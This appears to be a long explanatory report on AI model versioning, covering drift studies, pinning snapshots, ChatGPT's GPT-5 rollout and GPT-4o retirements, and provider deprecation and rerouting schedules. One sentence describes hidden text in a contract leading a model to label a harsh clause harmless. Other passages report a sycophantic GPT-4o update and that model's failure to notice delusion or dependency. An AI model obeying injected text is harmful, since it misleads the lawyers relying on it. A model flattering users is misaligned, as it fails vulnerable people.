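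In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first edition of the paper, they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. They also gave both versions 50 easy programming problems, and the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the researchers had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that nearly always answered "prime" would score far higher than one that nearly always answered "not prime". In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as it stood even if the code itself was correct.

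Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers. Accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, so the objection explained much, but not all, of the original result. The formatting change could also break a product that ran the code automatically, even if the model programmed as well as before.

The study compared two dated snapshots, so it did not contradict OpenAI's claim that each snapshot was static. It measured the differences a customer would see when moving from one to the other. To find out whether a model changes while its name stays the same, researchers need to test the same endpoint repeatedly or compare it with a trusted copy of the model.

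Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a trusted copy in *Model Equality Testing*. They collected answers from an API and from the published weights of the same model, using the same prompts, and calculated

difference = *S*(A, A) + *S*(R, R) − 2*S*(A, R)

where A is the set of answers from the API, R is the set from the reference copy, and *S* is the average similarity between pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result should be close to zero. The test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

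With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against various deliberate changes to a model. The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A host may have compressed the weights to save money, for example, or used different code to select tokens, so the difference does not prove that the answers were worse or that anyone meant to deceive customers.

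This method needs a reference copy, which customers do not have for closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitoring avoids that problem by comparing each endpoint with its own past behavior, but it could miss a difference that was already there when monitoring began.

### Search tools, vendors and open weights

If the contract tool pins its model and uses web search to check the current rules on rental deposits, the weights stay fixed, but the search may return a different page tomorrow. Some providers version such tools separately, and a later edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* explains this for web search and code execution. Pinning the search tool fixes how the model calls it and the format of the results, but the websites can still change.

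The developer can save the pages that the search returned for each test case and reuse them in later tests. If the answers get worse with the saved pages, the cause is probably the model or the serving stack. If they get worse only with live results, the cause is probably the search. The product itself still needs live search, because lawyers working on rental deposits need the current law.

A product's developer can also pin a model without keeping it fixed for the product's users. eCourtDate, which makes software for courts, tells customers of its chatbot API to keep calling a stable alias and let the company change the model behind it. This can suit customers who have nobody to test new models. But if eCourtDate pins a snapshot and later moves the alias to another one, its customers' results change on a date they did not choose.

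Users often do not know whether their vendor pins the model version. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a customer of Replit, a platform for building apps, asked whether Replit called a dated snapshot of GPT-4o or the moving alias. The customer needed to know whether a project would keep working after OpenAI withdrew the alias. A vendor can also rewrite its own prompt while keeping the model pinned, so a law firm that wants stable summaries should ask for the versions of both the model and the prompt.

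A customer gets the strongest pin by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It keeps a copy of the weights and records a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to check later that the file hasn't changed. It can also freeze the serving software and keep using the same type of chip. No provider can then reroute the customer's requests, alter its filters or retire the model. Outputs may still differ slightly if the machine processes requests in batches of varying size. The customer can reduce these differences by fixing the batch size, but this usually makes the service slower.

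The customer also becomes responsible for every fault in its own serving stack. Anthropic has specialist engineers and still needed weeks to find the three faults in its stack. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company avoids that work but gives a weaker pin, as Gao and colleagues' results show. The customer can still test the host against the published weights, which is impossible with a closed model.

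### The cost of staying on an old version

Customers who pin a model do not get improvements to its weights. Suppose a contract-review tool uses a pinned model, and hidden text in a contract can make the model label a harsh clause harmless. Even if the provider's next version resists this attack, the tool remains vulnerable until its developer switches to that version. Pinned customers do get fixes to the serving stack, such as OpenAI's repairs to image processing, because these do not depend on the model name.

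The work of migrating also builds up, so a developer moving an old product to GPT-6 Astra may have to deal with several changes at once. The developer can no longer set custom temperature and top-p values, get log probabilities or turn reasoning off, and the model can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses API.

If the product then gives worse answers, the developer has to work out whether the cause is the model, the settings or the new code. It is easier to move to the Responses API first, while still using the old model, and change the model afterwards. This works only if the developer starts before the old model retires.

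A provider can close a model version to new customers before deprecating it. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them, to preserve capacity. It said the models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice, so existing products could stay pinned to them.

Customers can reduce these costs by pinning the version in the live product and regularly testing the alias or the newest release, so that they learn about regressions before they have to switch. They should run the same tests on the pinned version too, because if both results fall on the same day, that suggests a problem in the serving stack or in the tests.

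A customer's contract can also help. FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model* recommends that suppliers test new versions thoroughly, monitor user feedback for regressions, and provide a sandbox where customers can try a new version before using it in their products. Customers should have procedures for testing, migrating and rolling back, and regularly audit which versions they are running.

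FINOS also recommends including the model version in the product's outputs so that staff can trace a bad answer later. The contract tool's developer could record the time, platform, snapshot, prompt version and versions of any tools with each summary. The developer could not have detected Anthropic's faults in 2025 from the snapshot name. But once Anthropic published the dates, the developer could have used the recorded times and platforms to find the summaries that needed rechecking.

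FINOS's list concerns model versions, so a customer worried about the serving stack would have to ask for additional terms, such as notice of infrastructure changes likely to affect answers and a report after each fault giving the dates, platforms and share of requests affected. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small firm will usually have to accept the provider's standard contract and rely on its own tests and records.

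## Why consumer chat products often change for everyone at once

Developers who call an API can pin a model snapshot, but people who use a chat app can choose only from the models the app offers that day. When they complain that an app changed for everyone at once, they may mean that the provider skipped a staged rollout, that users couldn't decline the update when it reached them, or that they couldn't return to the old version afterwards. A staged rollout helps only with faults, while letting users return to the old version also helps those who dislike an update that works as intended.

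### How suddenly ChatGPT changes

Most new ChatGPT models reach users over days or weeks. BGR reported a gradual rollout for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT release notes* record similar ones for later models.

| New model | Who received it, and when | Could users keep an older model? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Pro, then Plus and Team the next week, then Enterprise and Edu | Yes, because GPT-4.5 was optional |
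| GPT-5, August 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro and Team over several days, then Enterprise and Edu | Not at first |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, spring 2026 | All users, starting on the same day | Paid users could, for three months |
| GPT-6, October 2026 | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, then Free and Go from the next day | GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the app, with retirement planned for December |

Changes to settings can be more abrupt. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at the Standard and Light settings. Its notes give a single date for the change, with no mention of a gradual rollout. The change also accidentally lowered the Extended setting, so people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the old level on 4 February.

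The provider can usually return to an earlier version of a model even when users cannot. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. Users had no part in either decision. OpenAI withdrew the snapshot because its automatic monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

Business accounts get more control than personal ones. Administrators' settings affect when Enterprise members receive GPT-6, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains how workspaces can turn on some older models for a limited transition period. Free users have the least control. For example, they could not keep GPT-5.3 Instant when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it.

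Updates can also differ by subscription plan. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free, Go and signed-out users. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro did not change.

Users of Anthropic's products have also differed in how much control they had over changes. Pro subscribers in the desktop app, for example, could not undo the lower reasoning effort of March 2026, although other Claude Code users could. Changes therefore often don't reach everyone at once, but most users can do little to delay them.

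### The launch of GPT-5

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT's paying users picked from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, argued that this menu was so confusing that many people stayed with the default, GPT-4o, and missed a year of improvements. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to make the choice for them. A router, which Altman called the autoswitcher, would send each request to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers.

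OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. As each personal account received GPT-5, it was supposed to lose eight older models, including GPT-4o, with no period in which the user could try both. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, so a chat begun with o3 continued in GPT-5 Thinking. The API still offered the old models.

The router broke that day and was down for several hours. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Paying users could select GPT-5 Thinking manually, but free users had no other model to choose. Altman said OpenAI was also adjusting how the router chose a model.

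The rollout was still incomplete on 8 August. A writer at 9to5Mac (2025) had GPT-5 on an iPhone, while the Mac app and the website still gave him GPT-4o. Altman said the rollout was taking longer than planned because of its scale, and that API traffic had roughly doubled in 24 hours. OpenAI later confirmed that GPT-5 had reached all Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, The Decoder reported.

Many people wanted GPT-4o back. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on it for creative collaboration and roleplay, and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which another user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the protests grew over the first weekend.

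Altman quickly backed down, saying around midday in California on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and a new setting restored o3 and GPT-4.1. Free users did not get GPT-4o back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew the model again.

Two days later, Altman told reporters over dinner that OpenAI had made mistakes in the rollout. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the company had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model and had not considered how attached some people were to the old one. Altman said only a very small percentage of users had such intense relationships with a model.

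Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said use of the app had risen since the launch. This suggests the protesters were a minority, but it is weak evidence that the launch went well for existing users. Use can rise even as some of them leave or are distressed, if a famous new model attracts enough new people.

### The second retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said feedback about GPT-4o's warmth and creative uses had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

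OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o each day could mean about 100,000 people, as Fortune (2026) calculated from an estimated 100 million daily users. The result depends heavily on the total used. Applying 0.1% to the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025 would give 700,000, although a weekly total is a less natural match for a daily figure. The number of people affected could also be larger than a daily count because some people may have used GPT-4o only occasionally.

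The percentage is also hard to interpret as a measure of demand because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted all users and one in 20 paid, 0.1% of the total would be 2% of those who could choose it. Some people may have wanted GPT-4o but been unwilling to pay for it.

Business, Enterprise and Edu customers had a longer transition. According to OpenAI's help site, they could keep GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. OpenAI also left GPT-4o in the API when it removed the model from the app.

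| Model leaving ChatGPT | Announcement | Retirement | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven others | 7 August 2025 | During the GPT-5 rollout | None |
| GPT-4o, after its return | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | Planned for 23 December 2026 | 30 days |

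OpenAI has therefore given notice of these retirements since the GPT-5 launch, but has not settled on a standard period. GPT-4o, the model that prompted Altman's promise, got the shortest notice of those in the table. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* notes that the retirements of GPT-4.5 and o3 affected only paying users, because only subscribers could use those models in ChatGPT.

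### Serving capacity

A model can occupy many chips even when few people use it. Suppose one copy needs eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and the provider keeps two copies in each of five regions so that one failure does not stop the service there. The model then occupies 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 accelerators.

Suppose that each copy can handle 100 conversations at a time, and that the service has 100,000 at its busiest. The main model needs about 1,000 copies, or 8,000 accelerators. An old version with 0.1% of the conversations needs only one copy, but the provider has to keep ten. The old version then uses 1% as many accelerators as the main model to serve 0.1% of the conversations. Eight such versions would use 640 accelerators.

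OpenAI was short of chips in August 2025. When Altman brought back the older models, he limited GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because, he said, it "costs a lot of GPUs". The Stack reported that he warned of "capacity tradeoffs" and prioritized existing paying users, then API customers, then improvements to the free service.

But capacity does not explain the removal of GPT-4o very well. Turley told Heath, in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that it "definitely wasn't a cost thing". OpenAI's actions support him, though a company may prefer not to admit that it is saving money. It restored GPT-4o to paying users the same week Altman said the company was out of GPUs. It also had to run GPT-4o for API customers. If the app could share those copies, keeping the model in ChatGPT would have required more chips only for the extra traffic.

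Capacity does limit how quickly a provider can roll back. In the example, a provider that had moved everyone to a new version could move them back immediately only if it had another 8,000 accelerators already loaded with the old one. Otherwise, it has to reload the old version onto chips that are serving the new one, which takes time. If it stops early in a ramp, most of the old copies are still running, so moving users back requires much less spare hardware or reloading.

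### One default for hundreds of millions of people

OpenAI said it removed the old models to make ChatGPT simpler. Turley said that the vast majority of its 700 million weekly users used only the default, and that choosing a model for each request was "really cognitively overwhelming". A single default also gives support staff and teachers only one product to explain.

This is a good reason to choose a sensible default, but it doesn't require removing the alternatives. Keeping an older model in the menu doesn't affect users who never open the menu. OpenAI reached the same compromise within days of releasing GPT-5, keeping it as the default and offering GPT-4o in the menu to paying users.

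On 14 September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically switching ChatGPT Plus and Pro users from fast answers to reasoning. They can now select more reasoning themselves, although ChatGPT may still change models for safety reasons.

The default also determines which model most people use. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4o as the default and offered GPT-5 as an option, many users might never have tried GPT-5, as Willison thought had happened with earlier models. A provider that wants people to benefit from an improved model therefore has a reason to make it the default, though this doesn't justify removing the old one.

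### Features that depend on one model

New features can make an old model harder to keep. Canvas, ChatGPT's separate workspace for editing documents and code, did not work with the GPT-5.5 models after an update on 28 May 2026. OpenAI moved canvas's main functions into ordinary chat replies. Paid users could keep canvas for a while by choosing an older model, but they lost both when OpenAI retired those models.

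If an app has five features that depend on the model, offering three models instead of one raises the number of combinations to test from five to 15. The developers also have to explain why a button appears in one conversation and not in another. OpenAI has not given this extra work as its reason for retiring GPT-4o; it is an inference from how the app works.

The objection is that ChatGPT already manages such differences. GPT-6's interactive answers, which can include calculators and diagrams, work with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with the Pro setting, which uses GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI can support three current models with different features, it can support an older one for a few months. It could leave new features out of the old model and tell users which ones are missing.

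### Publicity and competition

A launch gets more attention if people who read about a model can try it in the app the same day. Competition adds to the pressure to release to everyone at once. In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, Heath (2026) reported that Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, hoped a new model would end the company's internal "Code Red", a period of urgent work on ChatGPT. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* reports that Turley prefers "maximally accelerated" work to perfection.

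Neither article shows that publicity or competition determined the schedule for GPT-5. OpenAI has staged other prominent launches, including GPT-4.5, which only Pro subscribers could use on the first day. Competition may explain why a company hurries to release a new model, but it gives no obvious reason to remove the old one on the same day. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 and got a lot of publicity, most of it unwelcome.

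### Safety fixes

Providers have a stronger case for a sudden change when the old version is harming people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update rather than phasing it out over several weeks, and few people would have wanted a slower withdrawal. If users can keep any version, some will keep one with a known fault, perhaps because they like the fault.

OpenAI later found a way to protect users of an old model without removing it. In autumn 2025, it began testing a system that could answer a sensitive or emotional message with GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Turley said that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to handle signs of distress better and began sending some of these conversations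 to it.

This kind of routing weakens the argument that safety requires a single version. It also undermines the user's choice, since somebody who picked GPT-4o for a difficult conversation might get another model when they most wanted GPT-4o. It works only for problems the router can detect, and it could miss a conversation in which the model gradually encourages a delusion without any one message looking alarming.

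### A web service needs no installation

With traditional software, the old program stays on a computer until someone installs a new one. A chat app sends each message to the provider's servers, so the provider can change the model without the user doing anything. Siegler compares this with the changes Facebook and Google used to make to their algorithms behind the scenes. He adds that GPT-5 was different because OpenAI also removed a visible menu that people had been using.

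Central control makes both abrupt and gradual changes easy. The provider can assign each account to a version and reverse the assignment later, without waiting for users to download anything. Central control therefore explains how OpenAI could remove eight models in one rollout, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to do so.

Simplicity and capacity best explain why ChatGPT does not keep every old model for years, but they don't explain why a model should disappear on the day its successor arrives. The plainest explanation for that is what Altman later told reporters, that OpenAI expected people to like the new version and misjudged how many would miss the old one.

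### User choice and one current version

A user who can stay on an old model has time to finish a project and learn how the new one behaves. Even if the new model is better, a novelist halfway through a book may need the old one to keep the style consistent. OpenAI said some subscribers had asked for GPT-4o back because they needed more time to move their creative work.

Users' attachment to a model is harder to weigh. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison describes, pointed to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That was a reason to make ChatGPT more careful, but suddenly removing GPT-4o could also hurt people who had come to depend on it. The people most at risk from GPT-4o may be among those most upset by its removal.

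More notice would not have resolved every complaint. Fortune reported that some GPT-4o users objected to GPT-5.2 partly because its guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed with the older model. OpenAI considered those guardrails an improvement. These users disagreed with the company about what the product should do, and getting 90 days' notice instead of 15 would probably not have changed that.

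The case for one current version gets stronger with time. Fixes to the newest model do not automatically reach old ones, and each old version gives the provider more to monitor. OpenAI said that retiring models let it concentrate on those that most people use. A reasonable compromise is to let users stay on the previous version for a fixed period, unless a fault is serious enough to justify withdrawing it immediately. This keeps most of the benefits of continuity and avoids most of the problems with old versions, which come from keeping them indefinitely.

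Free users should have this option too. They are often the least able to pay to get an older model back, and their conversations can matter just as much to them. A provider could reasonably give them a shorter period or lower usage limits, but OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, which made access to the older model a paid feature.

### What a slower consumer rollout would require

A provider would first have to separate the launch of a new model from the change of default. It could offer the model as an option on launch day, which would satisfy reviewers and enthusiasts, and move everyone else over the following weeks. Users who opt in are not typical, so the provider would still need to test the new version on a random group before changing the default. For an app with 700 million weekly users, 1% is 7 million people, so the first random group could be much smaller than that and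 still give useful results.

Each account should get the same model version on the phone app, the desktop app and the website. Otherwise someone may see two versions in one day, as the writer at 9to5Mac did, and not know whether a bad answer came from the model or from a fault in one app. Each reply should also show which model produced it. Altman promised in August 2025 to make this clearer.

Keeping old versions available need not take much extra capacity. People who stay on an old version are not using the new one, so most of the traffic moves between them. If a provider releases a new default every 45 days and keeps each old one for 90, it has two old versions running at any time. In the earlier example, their minimum copies would occupy 160 accelerators, or 2% of the 8,000 that the main model needs. The provider would need a larger reserve if many people might switch back on the same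 day. Keeping enough idle copies to move 10% of users back immediately would take another 800 accelerators.

The provider would also need a fixed notice period, a list of the features that each old model lacks, and an emergency route for safety fixes. OpenAI already has some of the tools for this. Its GPT-6 Rosalind Research model, for life sciences work, is off by default and starts with a two-week preview for Enterprise administrators, so they can decide who gets access before the preview ends. Personal accounts have no administrator, but the app could ask their owners whether to switch now or at the end of the month.

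## Deprecation schedules and how long a pinned version lasts

Developers who use an API usually get more time to move off an old model than people who use a chat app. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but plans to keep two snapshots of it in the API until 14 January 2027. But a pinned version lasts only as long as the provider serves it, so developers need to know when it will be shut down and what will happen to requests after that.

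### What providers call each stage

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines four model states. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic advises against using it and has named a replacement and a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail.

OpenAI lists only three states: active, deprecated and shutdown. In August 2026 it also used "legacy" for models that no longer received updates, as an early warning, with no date attached, that developers should probably switch to another model.

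"Deprecated" is the most confusing of these words. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a deprecation as an announcement that Google no longer supports a model and will shut it down soon. But when Google announced the deprecation of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it was already sending that model's requests to another model. Two days earlier, it had deprecated an image model without giving a shutdown date. Claude Mythos Preview has also been deprecated since June 2026 with no retirement date, although Anthropic's definition calls for one.

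OpenAI uses "deprecated" in two senses on one page. By its definition, a deprecated model still works, but it also tells customers that their fine-tuned models (versions trained further on a customer's own examples) will stop working when the base model "is deprecated". According to the same page, fine-tuned models last until the base model shuts down. Developers should therefore plan around the shutdown date.

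### How much notice providers promise

| Provider and models | Published rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days |
| Google, Gemini API | Advance notice, with no stated minimum |
| Google Cloud, stable Gemini models | A date once the next stable version is out, and no new access in the last month |
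| Microsoft Foundry, Claude models | Anthropic's dates |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude models | Amazon's own dates |

OpenAI's specialised variants include models for chat, programming and deep research. The company can shorten any of its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons, but promises to give as much notice as is reasonably possible.

Sixty days is enough for some products but not others. GitLab's practice is to finish migrations two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff, so its teams would have 32 to 46 of the 60 days, which might be too few for the more complex migrations.

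A provider can also change its notice rule after a customer has chosen a model. In June 2026 OpenAI gave users of its older image models about six months' notice, and in August image models were still not in the group of models that get three months' notice. By November OpenAI had added them to that group, and on 10 November it gave three months' notice for gpt-image-2, which was released in April.

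OpenAI and Anthropic both email customers who are using a model that is due to be retired. Anthropic emails only customers of its own Claude API and tells those on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. Developers can partly automate the tracking of retirements. OpenAI's API includes a shutdown date in its list of models, and Anthropic lets customers export a record of which models each API key has called. That record could help the contract tool's developer find a forgotten script that still calls an old snapshot.

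### How much notice they have given

Anthropic used to give much more notice than it promised. In January 2025 it announced the retirement of Claude 2 181 days ahead, and in June 2025 it announced the retirement of Claude 3 Opus 189 days ahead. It gave between 60 and 62 days in each of its six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026, so customers should plan on getting the promised minimum.

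OpenAI has mostly given at least as much notice as its policy requires. It gave exactly six months for GPT-5 and o3, and three months for computer-use-preview, although its policy for previews would have allowed a few weeks.

The clearest exception came on 14 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. None of these is a preview, an image model or an obvious specialised variant, so the six-month rule seems to apply, but customers got three months' notice. OpenAI's deprecation page gives no explanation and does not mention safety or compliance. That April, the company had given six months' notice for an older GPT-4o snapshot. Customers who need six months' notice should therefore try to get it written into a contract.

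Google has given some of the shortest notice. On 26 February 2026, it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, 11 days later. The model was less than four months old, and Google had pointed the alias gemini-pro-latest to it in January.

Users of stable models have had short notice too. On 15 June 2026, Google announced that it would remove its Veo 2 and Veo 3 video models from the Gemini API on 30 June, though in May Google Cloud had listed the same date for its own customers. Google's changelog didn't mention the change to Gemini 3.7 Flash until the day it took effect.

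### How long models last

The table below shows the number of months from a model's release until its retirement, or until Google begins rerouting its requests. For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the count starts on the date in the snapshot's name, which can be a few days before the release.

| Model | Released | Retired or rerouted | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
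| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 (planned) | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
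| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 5 |
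| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 2 |

Lifetimes have shortened at OpenAI and Anthropic. At Google, they were 12 to 17 months for the older models in the table but a few months for some released in 2026.

Part of the recent fall could arise because the table includes only models that the provider has already retired or set a retirement date for. Any models released in 2026 that will last for years are therefore missing. This omission matters most for Google. It explains much less of the change at OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI has set dates for its main text models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and Anthropic has set them for every Claude model from 2024 and 2025 except Haiku 4.5.

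Testing and migration shorten the time a customer can use a model. Suppose the contract tool's developer takes three months after a release to test and adopt a model, and wants to stop using it a month before it retires. The developer would get 12 months of stable use from GPT-5 and eight from Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash would retire before the developer had finished testing it.

The choice of replacement affects how soon the developer has to migrate again. When OpenAI retired chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, it recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement. OpenAI shut that model down in July, so customers who followed the advice had to move twice in about five months. The recommendation can also change during the notice period. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5 customers, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

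Anthropic makes this easier to plan by publishing an earliest retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release. A customer leaving Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November 2026 could move to Sonnet 4.6, which might retire as early as 17 February 2027, or to Sonnet 5.5, which will last until at least 28 September 2027. If both pass the customer's tests, the newer model is the better choice, even if the older one needs fewer prompt changes.

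Fine-tuning a model does not make it last longer. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose their versions when the base model shuts down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January. Those who rely on this service therefore have to start training any replacement by then or try to get the same results from a prompt.

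### An error or a different model

After the retirement date, a request for the old model either fails or goes to another model. On the Claude API, it fails with a 404 ("not found") error. Google Cloud says its retired models typically return the same code. If the request is rerouted, the old name still works but points to a different model, so a pinned name starts to behave like an alias.

Google has turned off some retired models and redirected the names of others to a replacement. It turned off Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026 and told developers to choose another model. But when it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, even though it defines a shutdown as the endpoint no longer being available. It has since redirected several more models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's changelog, is the source for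 the changes from November onwards.

| Model requested | Model that answers | From |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9 March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 Preview | Gemini Embedding 2 | 6 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 December 2026 |
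| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 15 December 2026 (planned) |

Some of these changes are much less risky than others. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. If a new model's numbers did not match the old ones, customers would have to convert their whole archive again. Google said that Gemini Embedding 2 has the same numerical space, price and request format as its preview, so customers needed to change only the model name.

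Gemini 4 Carbon has the same prices and request format as the model it replaces, but it can use more tokens to reason about complex tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Releasebot reproduces Google's advice to check output limits and timeouts before the switch. A product that cancels requests after 30 seconds could start to fail even if every answer from the new model is better.

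The replacements for Gemini 2.5 differ more from the originals. TecAdmin (2026), a technology site, checked Google's pages on 16 November and quotes the rerouting notice. It points out that customers who chose the Pro model for long, careful reasoning now get a Flash model, and Flash customers get the cheaper Flash-Lite. Google charges them the new model's rates. The replacements also reject some settings that Gemini 2.5 accepted, including a token budget for reasoning, so a rerouted request that uses one of these settings can still return an error.

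### The changing dates for Gemini 2.5

Google changed its plans for the Gemini 2.5 models several times in a year. In December 2025, *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese edition of Google's deprecation page, gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One developer, who was preparing to leave 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro by 17 June but could find only previews to replace them, asked about stable replacements in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a thread on Google's forum. Moving a commercial product to a preview would have meant even shorter notice.

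By June 2026, Google had moved the earliest date to 16 October. It removed the date on 3 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. On 18 September, Google closed the models to new users but described them as "not deprecated". It announced their deprecation 45 days later, on 2 November, and rerouting began 29 days after that.

Google had described the listed dates as the earliest possible, so moving them back broke no promise and gave customers more time. But customers who had hurried to meet the June date did the work months earlier than necessary. Others could reasonably have postponed it after reading on 18 September that Google would serve the models "until further notice", and they then had 29 days. A later date that Google would not bring forward might have been more useful to both groups.

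The dates also depend on where a customer buys the model. Google removed the embedding model text-embedding-004 from the Gemini API in January 2026, but Google Cloud planned to keep it until April 2027. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still included Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash in a list of supported models on 16 November, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began rerouting requests for them.

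The difference can also go the other way. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, another forum thread, a developer noticed that Google Cloud planned to retire the model on 20 October 2026 while the Gemini API had no date for it, and asked whether this was a documentation mistake or a difference in policy. Customers who use a cloud platform should check that platform's own list of retirement dates, even when the same company runs both services.

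### Why providers retire models

Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new releases. The number of versions in service depends on how often a provider releases models and how long it keeps each one. When releases and retirements are roughly in balance,

*N* = *r* × *L*

where *N* is the number of versions in service, *r* is the number released each year and *L* is the average lifetime in years.

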